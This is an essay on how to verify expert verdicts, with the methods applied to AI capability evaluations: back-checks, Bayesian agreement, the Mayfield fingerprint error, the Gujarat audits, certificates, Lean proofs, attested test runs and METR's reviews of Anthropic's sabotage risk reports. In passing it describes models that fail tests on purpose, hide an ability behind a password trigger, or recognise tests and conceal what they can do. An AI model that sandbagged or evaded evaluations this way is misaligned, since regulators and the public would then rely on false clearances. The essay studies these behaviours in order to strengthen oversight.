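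A back-check is a re-performance on a sample of verdicts chosen without the evaluator's knowledge. An agency that repeated 20 of an evaluator's 200 tests would learn roughly how often that evaluator's results hold up. An evaluator who knows that any report may be in the sample also has a reason to be careful and honest. Back-checks have the same blind spots as any other re-performance, and this one would give no direct evidence about the other 180 tests.

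### When a second clearance adds evidence

Two experts who agree are not always better evidence than one. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when they are. Suppose a novice knows that one expert believes a claim, and then learns that a second expert believes it too. The second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

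A second expert's agreement is evidence for her colleague's verdict only if she is more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong. If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1 and her agreement adds nothing. This is true of a disciple who repeats whatever a guru says, but it is also true of an expert who agrees 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, if she is just as likely to agree when her colleague is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

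When half of all models are dangerous, the evaluator from the earlier table clears 500 dangerous models and 4,750 harmless ones out of every 10,000, which leaves a 9.5 per cent chance that a cleared model is dangerous. A second, equally skilled evaluator now tests the cleared models. If its mistakes are independent of the first evaluator's, it clears 10 per cent of the 500 dangerous ones and 95 per cent of the 4,750 harmless ones. The chance that a model cleared by both is dangerous is then

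50 / (50 + 4,512.5) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 per cent. An evaluator that merely copied the first verdict would clear all 5,250 models and leave the chance at 9.5 per cent. If the second evaluator repeats 80 per cent of the first one's misses but judges the harmless models independently, the result is

400 / (400 + 4,512.5) ≈ 0.081.

| How the second evaluator behaves | Dangerous models that both clear | Harmless models that both clear | Chance that a twice-cleared model is dangerous |
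|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes | 50 | 4,512.5 | 1.1% |
| Repeats 80% of the first one's misses | 400 | 4,512.5 | 8.1% |
| Repeats 95% of the first one's misses | 475 | 4,512.5 | 9.5% |
| Copies the first verdict | 500 | 4,750 | 9.5% |

The evaluator that repeats 95 per cent of the misses runs its own tests and sometimes disagrees, but it clears 95 per cent of the remaining models whether they are dangerous or harmless.

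The independent evaluator and the one that repeats 80 per cent of the first evaluator's misses can both detect 90 per cent of dangerous models overall, so a regulator could not tell them apart by their detection rates. It would have to know how often each made the same mistakes as the first evaluator on the same models. In the earlier cost example, a second team was worth hiring only if it found at least 21 per cent of the first team's misses. The evaluator that repeats 80 per cent of them finds only 20 per cent, so it would not be worth hiring.

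Goldman describes two ways a second expert can be independent enough to add evidence. She may reach her view without relying on the first expert, as a second eyewitness or a scientist running a separate experiment does. Or she may start from his reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. The number of experts on each side is therefore a poor guide when they disagree, since a few who reached their opinions separately can provide more evidence than a larger group who relied on each other.

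### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI, whose computer searched the prints of more than 47 million people for the closest candidates. An FBI examiner matched the print to one candidate, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit reviewed it and agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and an expert appointed by the court also concluded that the print was his. But the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody.

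All four examiners were experienced. According to the *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, they were misled by an unusual likeness between the two men's fingers, which had as many as ten details in the same relative positions. The first examiner had charted fifteen matching details, but five did not exist on Daoud's finger. He had apparently seen them in Mayfield's clear print and read them into the blurred one from the bag. Each detail has a type, such as a ridge that ends or a ridge that forks, and he had classified only three of the ten real ones correctly.

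The examiners who agreed with the first examiner already knew his conclusion. The verifier knew that a colleague had made the identification. The head of the unit did not do a full examination, and admitted that his high regard for the other two had biased his review. The court's expert had no colleagues at the FBI to please, but he later recalled that after he found eight matching details his mind had shifted "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he knew the FBI's answer too.

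Some fingerprint experts the FBI asked to review the case thought this knowledge had tainted the later examinations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude this. The verifier had left no notes and declined an interview, and several colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's opinion sway him. The office also gave weight to the court's expert having made the same mistake without the same pressures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was free of workplace pressure but still subject to the expectation that the prints would match.

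The likeness between the prints might have fooled four examiners working independently. In the 2011 study described earlier, however, no two examiners made the same false identification, even with close lookalikes. Four independent mistakes on one print therefore seem unlikely, but the Madrid print may have been more misleading than any in the study.

On 13 April the Spanish laboratory told the FBI that its own comparison with Mayfield was negative. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. By Goldman's reasoning, one dissent from a separate laboratory deserved more weight than the agreement of two colleagues who knew what the first examiner had decided.

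The head of the FBI unit said that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking over in 2001, although his staff had completed thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been almost always right, but verifiers who agreed with everything would have produced the same record, so the FBI could not tell from it whether verification was working. To find out, it would have had to give verifiers some false matches and count how many they accepted.

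### The case for blind verification

Expectations can change an expert's judgement of evidence she has already judged. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. Each pair was actually one that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The researchers asked the examiners to ignore the story and judge only the prints. One examiner again declared a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

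The experiment had only five examiners and no comparison group who saw their old prints without the story, so it can't show how common such reversals are. Examiners also change their minds for no apparent reason. In the retest study described earlier, about 11 per cent of identifications changed after seven months. At that rate alone, the chance of four or more changes among five examiners would be less than one in a thousand, so the story probably had an effect. But the story was extreme. Verifiers are seldom told that they are looking at a notorious mistake, and most would expect a colleague's match to be right.

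A simple model shows why even a mild tendency to defer is harmful. Take the independent second evaluator from the table and tell it the first verdict. Let *g* be the proportion of cases in which it would have disagreed but now gives way. It then repeats a wrong clearance with probability 0.10 + 0.90*g*, and a right one with probability 0.95 + 0.05*g*. The difference between the two, on which the value of its agreement depends, is

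(0.95 + 0.05*g*) − (0.10 + 0.90*g*) = 0.85(1 − *g*).

Suppose the first evaluator has cleared 500 dangerous models and 4,750 harmless ones. If the second evaluator never defers to the first, the difference between its chances of clearing a harmless model and a dangerous one is 0.85. If it always defers, the difference is zero because it only copies the first verdict. If it defers half the time, it clears 275 of the dangerous models and about 4,631 of the harmless ones. The chance that a twice-cleared model is dangerous is then 5.6 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent, about five times as high, even though the second evaluator is just as skilled.

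In a blind verification, the second examiner does not know the first result, so she cannot defer to it. But she also can't use anything useful the first examiner noticed, which rules out the second of Goldman's routes to independence. A laboratory can get most of both benefits by having her record her own verdict before she reads the other report, and explain in writing if she then changes her mind.

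Even when the first result is hidden, a verifier can infer it if the laboratory asks for verification only after an examiner has found a match. After the Mayfield case, a team reviewing the FBI's procedures proposed adding decoy prints, so that up to 10 per cent of blind verifications would contain no match. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* suggested spreading false matches across all verifications, because examiners would otherwise know when to be careful.

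The FBI found suitable decoys hard to produce and chose another method, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The method requires a blind verification whenever an examiner has reached a conclusion about only one print, whether that conclusion is a match, an exclusion or inconclusive. A supervisor picks the verifier from a different team and supplies unmarked photographs. The examiners the office interviewed said they could not guess the original result, and all of them had been involved in at least a few disagreements. This is a marked change from 2004, though the evidence for it is what employees told their own department's inspector general. Most matches still go to a verifier who knows the first result.

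A regulator could use the same method for AI models. If it sends a second team only the models that the first team cleared, the second team will know what the first verdict was. The regulator could also include some models that the first team reported as dangerous, and see whether the second team finds the danger too.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Back-checks are meant to change how evaluators behave as well as to catch their mistakes. The best evidence that they can change behavior comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Members of an audit team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and the average audit price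 was about 24,000 rupees, less than the required measurements would have cost at most of the plants.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants. They chose 233 by lot and left the other 240 under the old rules. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to the chosen plants at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

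Near the end of the experiment, the same colleges also took back-check readings at some plants under the old system. They found that auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants complied, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings were over the limit. Suspiciously, 73 per cent of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings.

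Factories knew when the auditors were coming and may have run cleaner that day, so a higher reading later doesn't prove that an auditor lied. But cleaner running would not easily explain why so many figures fell just below the limit. The 29 per cent may not apply to all the plants under the old system, because the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new one.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, but some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-check readings.

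In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the higher figures were not due to better auditors. Even with full knowledge of a firm's qualifications, a factory's neighbour could not have predicted this difference without knowing who had chosen and paid the firm for that audit, and whether anyone might repeat its measurements.

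The factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the high readings were genuine.

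The researchers introduced all the changes as one package, so the more honest reporting and cleaner factories can't be credited to back-checks alone. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing lenient auditors, and the higher fee paid for measurements that auditors had previously skipped. Either change might have made reports more honest even if nobody had repeated a reading. The researchers think back-checks alone would have been a weak incentive, since a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients.

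The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. At the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the researchers had not assigned the bonus to some plants and withheld it from others, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that auditors under the old system became more accurate after an unexpected back-check. The bonus could not have worked without back-checks, because nobody would have known which auditors were accurate.

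### What customers could verify

A laboratory experiment on dishonest sellers may seem to show that verification does little. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011) studied services such as car repairs and medical treatment, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. They had 936 participants play sellers and customers. Each customer had a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller knew which. A seller could cheat by providing too little treatment, providing more than needed, or charging for expensive treatment and providing the cheap kind.

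In some versions the researchers imposed "liability", which required sellers to provide enough treatment to solve the problem. In others they introduced "verifiability", which let customers see which treatment they had received, so a seller could not charge for one and provide the other. Economic theory predicted that either rule would be enough to make the market efficient, but verifiability made only a small difference, while liability made a large one.

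Verifiability in this sense is much narrower than verification of a verdict. The customer, like the driver with new brake pads in Levy's example, could confirm what the mechanic had fitted but not whether the car had needed it. A regulator would be in the same position if it could confirm only that the evaluator had done the two weeks of testing required by the contract. The back-checks in Gujarat tested the reported result itself, so the small effect of verifiability in the laboratory is not evidence against back-checks.

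The experiment also does not show that liability can replace checking. Its rules made it impossible for a liable seller to provide too little treatment. Outside a laboratory, someone has to discover that a verdict was wrong before anyone can hold the evaluator liable, and a missed capability may stay hidden for years.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose an agency repeats *n* of an evaluator's verdicts, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the evaluator's true error rate is *e*, and the checks catch every error, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

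*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 20 clean checks, the bound is about 14 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent after 59 clean checks (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049) and to 1 per cent after 299. The best clearances in the earlier table have a 0.55 per cent chance of being wrong. An agency would need more than 540 clean checks to confirm that figure, and few AI evaluators have issued that many verdicts.

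A small sample can still be quite good at revealing that something is wrong. Suppose an evaluator has reported 200 findings, 10 of them false, and an agency checks 20 at random. The chance that all 10 false findings are outside the sample is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34,

so the agency will catch at least one about 66 per cent of the time. If it checked 40, a fifth of the findings, as in Gujarat, it would catch at least one about 90 per cent of the time. But with 20 checks it will find only one of the ten on average, and people will go on relying on the other nine. An agency that finds one error should therefore check more of that evaluator's work instead of just correcting the one report.

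A re-examination that finds no errors may also have checked the wrong cases. After the Mayfield error, the FBI re-examined 16 earlier identifications that, like his, had come from a database search with a digital image. Different examiners, who did not know the original conclusions, confirmed all 16. These were all the identifications of that type, and slightly more than 1 per cent of all those from database searches. Even if they had been a random sample, the result would have been compatible with an error rate of up to 17 per cent. The FBI had for a time blamed digital images for the error, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that they were not a major cause. It suggested re-examining cases where a database search had linked a suspect to the crime by a single print. That would be a better way to find mistakes like the Mayfield error, but only a random sample would show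 how often the laboratory was wrong overall.

All these figures assume that a repeated test exposes every error. If the back-checkers notice only a fifth of the evaluator's mistakes because they repeat the rest, 59 clean checks will be compatible with an error rate of about 25 per cent instead of 5. The agency could bring that figure back to 5 per cent by doing about 300 checks with the same method, or by finding a method that is not prone to the same mistakes.

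## Checking a verdict without repeating the work

A team that repeats an evaluator's tests needs much the same skills as the evaluator, but some verdicts come with evidence that people without those skills can check.

Cryptographers illustrate this with a story about two people called Peggy and Victor. Peggy has two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Victor is red-green colour-blind, so they look the same to him, and he suspects that they are. He hides both behind his back and brings one out for Peggy to see. Then he hides it again, brings out either the same ball or the other one, choosing at random, and asks whether he switched. If Peggy sees two colours, she can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical she can only guess, and the chance that a bluffer guesses right in 20 rounds running is

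1/2²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

Victor now has excellent evidence for a conclusion he could never have reached by looking at the balls himself, so a person can verify a conclusion without the competence to reach it. Victor doesn't need to know anything about Peggy's eyesight or honesty. Twenty right answers multiply the odds that she can tell the balls apart by about a million. Even if he had first thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that she could, the odds in her favour would now be more than a thousand to one. A clearance from the evaluator in the earlier table changes the odds by a factor of only 9.5.

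Victor has to run the test properly. If Peggy could see his hands in a mirror, she would pass with two identical balls. She would also pass with two red balls if one had a scratch that Victor couldn't feel, because her answers show that she can tell the balls apart, but not that she does it by colour.

### Certificates

A certificate is evidence that comes with a verdict and makes it easy to check. Someone who says that 8,051 is not a prime number can add that it equals 83 × 97, and anyone who can multiply can confirm this. Finding the factors takes longer. Existing computers can't factor some numbers with several hundred digits by any known method, but a laptop could multiply the factors in a fraction of a second. The multiplication confirms the verdict regardless of who found the factors or how.

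McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that software should let users check its answers. The user of an ordinary program usually can't tell whether a bug has made its answer wrong. A certifying program also gives her a certificate, which she can check by hand or with a much simpler program called a checker. She rejects the answer if the check fails. If it succeeds, she can rely on that answer even if the program has bugs that would make others wrong.

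One of their examples amounts to dividing people into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they quarrel with. If a program's verdict is "possible", its certificate is the list of teams, and the user only has to look for quarrels within each team. If the verdict is "impossible", the certificate is a ring of an odd number of people, each of whom quarrels with the next. Suppose Ann quarrels with Bob, Bob with Cat, Cat with Dan, Dan with Eve, and Eve with Ann. If Ann is on the red team, Bob must be on green, Cat on red, Dan on green and Eve on red, but then Eve is on the same team as Ann.

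The user only needs to see that this ring makes a division impossible. She doesn't need to know how the program found it, or why every group that can't be divided contains such a ring. McConnell and colleagues think it is as important for users to understand why a certificate proves the answer as it is for the checker to be simple.

Mehlhorn and a colleague came to this view after a bug in LEDA, their software library. One of its programs decided whether a network of points and lines could be drawn on paper without lines crossing. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, the program wrongly rejected some networks that could be drawn this way, and a user could not have told these rejections from correct ones. The replacement supports each "yes" with a layout that has no crossings and each "no" with a part of the network that makes crossings unavoidable.

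A checker may have bugs too, but it is usually short enough to prove correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes using proof software to do this for checkers from LEDA. The user still has to trust the proof software and the computer, but no longer has to trust the complicated program that produced the answer.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has found one.

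### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

A mathematical proof is a certificate for anyone who can follow it. For a research paper, that may be only a few dozen people. Mathematicians can widen that group by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from one of its models, with a Lean proof of each.

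OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might be wrong.

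OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The proof assistant Lean would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign, regardless of who wrote it.

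Readers of the manuscripts without a Lean proof have to rely on OpenAI's reputation or on specialists with time to check them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the manuscripts, he would probably have deleted them. Deleting an unreadable proof from an unknown author would be sensible, but a Lean proof from the same stranger would be as good as one from OpenAI.

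A Lean proof establishes only the statement typed into Lean, which may differ from the claim in the paper. For example, when Lean subtracts one counting number from another, it gives 0 if the answer would be negative. Lean therefore accepts a proof that some counting number stays the same when you subtract 1, because 0 − 1 gives 0, although ordinary arithmetic has no such number. Research statements depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could turn a hard problem into a trivial one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a person still has to read the formal statement and judge whether it expresses the intended problem.

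A Lean proof also can't show that a result is new. After the August release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. That statement could be false even if the proofs are valid.

### Why a clearance has no certificate

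Victor's test would be useless if Peggy claimed that the balls were the same colour. If that were true, she would be right about half the time, but she could get the same score if she saw a difference and answered at random. A regulator has the same problem with a model that fails every hacking task, since the model may be unable to do the tasks or may be failing them on purpose.

A recorded success is much better evidence. If a model breaks into a test network, the evaluator can save the commands it used, and the regulator's staff can run them against a fresh copy of the network to confirm that the attack works. The staff don't need to know how the model thought of the attack, but they do need some assurance that it chose the commands without human help and that the network was as well defended as the report says. With that assurance, one record is enough to show that the model can do the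 task.

No single record certifies that it can't. The regulator would need to know that every attempt would fail, whatever prompt, tools and time limit an attacker used. Some negative claims do have certificates. The ring of five people rules out every division into two teams. To show that 8,053 is prime, you only need to try dividing it by the 24 primes up to 89, because if it weren't prime, one of them would divide it. In both cases, mathematics guarantees that a short check covers every possibility, but no known theorem reduces all the ways into a computer network to a short list.

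Attackers can also make many more attempts than evaluators. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail in all 200 of an evaluator's attempts, but a criminal who makes 5,000 attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

An evaluator's standing therefore matters much more when she clears a model than when she reports a danger. If an unknown student sends the regulator a break-in that works when staff replay it, her lack of qualifications doesn't matter. But if she writes that she tried to make the model hack and it couldn't, the regulator has learned almost nothing until it knows how good she is and what she tried.

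### What can support a clearance

The regulator can find out whether an evaluator's test can detect danger by planting cases whose answers it already knows. It might send a model it knows can hack along with the others to be tested, without saying which one it is. If the evaluator had mistyped the network address, this model would fail along with the rest, and the regulator would know something was wrong with the test. The decoy prints proposed for the FBI's verifiers had a similar purpose.

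A few planted cases can expose a broken test, but they are too few to show that a test is excellent. By the formula in the previous section, an evaluator who detects all ten planted models could still be missing up to 26 per cent of models like them. Real dangerous models may also be harder to detect than planted ones. For example, if a developer plants a model trained to hide its hacking ability until someone types a password, the evaluator might learn to spot that trick but miss models that hide their ability in other ways.

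When a verdict is a list of weaknesses, planting known weaknesses beforehand can help estimate how many real ones the evaluator missed. Suppose a regulator plants 10 weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and the evaluator finds 8 of them along with 12 real ones. If the evaluator was as likely to find a real weakness as a planted one, there were probably about 15 real ones (12 / 0.8), and it missed about three. If it was only half as likely to find a real one, there were about 30, and it missed about 18.

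Evaluators can also disclose how hard they looked. If a team has a 10 per cent chance each working day of finding a capability that the model really has, it will miss the capability 66 per cent of the time in four days, which is how long SecureBio had, but only 12 per cent of the time in twenty. A regulator can't calculate this for a real team, because it doesn't know the daily chance. Teams also usually try the easiest approaches first, so the chance doesn't stay constant. But the regulator can't even guess unless the evaluator discloses how long the team worked, how many attempts it made and which tools it used.

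Disclosing the number of attempts also matters for positive results that lack certificates. OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Suppose it really solved 340 of them, and 1 per cent of the other 3,660 attempts produced a wrong proof that looked convincing. About 37 of the 377 apparent solutions would then be wrong, or nearly one in ten. If it had attempted only 400 problems and solved the same 340, the same error rate would probably produce at most one or two wrong proofs. The number of attempts makes no difference for a result with a sound Lean proof.

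Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI also released estimates of the computing power used. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show mathematicians where the model's limits are.

A third way to support a clearance is to invite people to refute it. A regulator could publish the clearance and offer $500,000 to anyone who gets the model to break into a specified test network. It wouldn't have to assess the contestants' qualifications, because a winning entry would be a recorded break-in that its staff could replay. The prize would also give people a reason to look for flaws in the clearance. Expert witnesses in court usually face an opponent with such a reason, but evaluators often don't.

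An unclaimed prize supports the clearance only to the extent that capable people tried to win it. They would need access to the model, enough time, and a prize worth more to them than keeping the method secret or selling it. The contest could also teach people how to misuse the model. For the most dangerous capabilities, a regulator might therefore admit only vetted teams working in a closed laboratory, though their failure would be weaker evidence because fewer people had tried.

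### Predictions and arguments

Some verdicts become easy to check later. Goldman's example is the prediction of an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. If an astronomer makes several such predictions and they come true, luck is a poor explanation, because the astronomer could have named so many other dates. A novice can then conclude that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is.

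An evaluator's predictions are useful evidence only if they could easily turn out wrong. "This model will cause no disaster in its first year" is a poor test. If 5 per cent of models are dangerous and a fifth of those cause a disaster within a year, someone who says this about every model will be right 99 per cent of the time. A better prediction would be that another team, with a month and no limit on the length of sessions, will fail to get the model to break into any of ten specified networks. A member of the public could check the result without knowing anything about hacking.

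The astronomer's listeners have plenty of time, but a regulator usually has to decide before the result is in. It could first allow a release to a few customers, then a general release only after the other team finishes. Otherwise the prediction will mainly help it decide how far to trust the evaluator's next verdict.

A reviewer can also take the evidence in a report as accurate and ask whether it supports the conclusion. It helps to write the report out as an argument:

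1. The model failed in all 200 attempts to break in.
2. Those attempts were as good as any that a real attacker would make.
3. So the model cannot break into a well-defended network.

A report might give the first premise in detail and never mention the second. A reviewer who saw that every session ended after an hour would know the second premise was false. She would also notice that the conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true, because 200 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5 per cent. The report should have said that the model rarely or never succeeds under the conditions tested.

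This kind of review takes little work and sometimes changes the result. Rearranging published counts was enough to correct the error rate for handwriting examiners, and nobody had to re-examine the documents. The independent reviews that Anthropic has proposed could include it.

### Attested test runs

A reader of an evaluator's report normally has only the evaluator's word that the test was run as described on the named model. The developer may not want to hand over its model, and the evaluator may not want to reveal its questions in case the developer trains the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce evidence about the test run while keeping the model and the questions secret.

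Their method uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that not even the computer's owner can look into or alter. It also uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can in practice make a different file with the same hash. The procedure has five steps:

1. The evaluator and the regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. The enclave starts up, and the hardware signs a statement of what software is running inside. The developer and the evaluator check this statement before they send anything.
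3. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends the test in the same way. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and calculates a single overall result.
5. The hardware signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model, the code and the data, and the record goes into a public log.

A customer who later uses the model in an enclave can receive a signed statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the model the evaluator tested. Without this statement, she can't be sure that the developer is running that model.

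The signed record is strong evidence that this test, run on this model, gave this result. How much that helps the regulator depends on what went wrong.

| Fault in the hacking evaluation | What attestation would do |
|---|---|
| The evaluator tested a different model | Expose it, because the hashes would not match |
| The evaluator left three successful attacks out of the total | Prevent it, if the agreed code counts every attempt |
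| Every session ended after an hour | Record the code that set the limit, so that anyone allowed to read the code could find it |
| The attacks went to the wrong address | Certify a worthless result |
| Multiple-choice questions stood in for hacking | Certify the score, which would still say little about hacking |
| The model recognised the test and hid its ability | Certify the misleading result |

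Attestation therefore mainly guards against dishonesty and mix-ups. A developer could still run the test ten times and publish only the most favourable record, unless the rules required every run to appear in the log.

Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon's cloud business. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from different makers, so that readers can choose which record to believe. But the developer would then have to put its model in several enclaves, and a flaw in any of them could leak it.

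A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. It convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, just as Victor learns that the balls differ without learning which one is red. A developer could publish the hash of its model and then prove mathematically that this model gave certain answers to certain questions, without showing anyone the model. Like an enclave's record, the proof would not show whether the questions were any good. Schnabl and colleagues describe an existing system of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than their own system.

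Their prototype was already slow and expensive. They tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations. Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for AI models. They say in the introduction that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but that figure is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave costs about 48 times as much.

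At those rates, a test that used a million tokens would cost $58 in the enclave instead of $1.20. Few regulators would mind the extra $57, but the test would take more than six days on one machine instead of about 83 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times, though they did not test this. When they wrote, secure hardware could not run a model across several graphics processors, which the largest models need.

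The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers used a compressed copy. It answered 51.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. An enclave can certify that a developer made the compressed copy from the full model, but not that the two are equally capable. The full model might therefore pass a hacking test that the compressed copy failed.

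## How verdicts about AI systems have been checked

Most AI models are cleared for release by the companies that made them. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a report that describes its tests for dangerous abilities and concludes that the risk is acceptable. There is no widely used standard for documenting these tests, and the reports vary greatly in detail. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks the companies' safety practices, argued that the reports mostly do not support the companies' claims. Models often scored well on the tests, but the companies seldom explained why such scores meant that the models were safe.

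Stein-Perlman could make this objection from the published reports alone, because anyone who writes out the argument can see that a premise is missing. But readers can't tell from those reports whether the company left out an unfavourable result or misdescribed how it trained the model. Checking that requires unpublished material, which a few outside evaluators have begun to examine.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

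Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about the risk from its own models. METR read each argument, asked for the evidence behind it and published an opinion on the main claims. It did not repeat Anthropic's tests, but it did draw on measurements it had made of the same models for other purposes. The first two reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, concern sabotage, in which a model acting on goals its developers did not intend helps to bring about a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or hiding flaws in code. The third review concerns models that could do research and development without people.

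| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models |
| Anthropic's claim | The risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low but not negligible | The same | The risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development is very low |
| Non-public evidence | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Further internal materials and some information from an earlier review |
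| METR's view of the claim | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| Main objection | The model might pursue bad goals without reasoning about them in writing | The model might recognise tests, and little evidence set a limit on its abilities | A staff survey carried too much weight |
| Changes to Anthropic's report | Revised passages on training, and added some detail about differences between models | Revisions that led METR to drop eight objections | METR expected a revised version |

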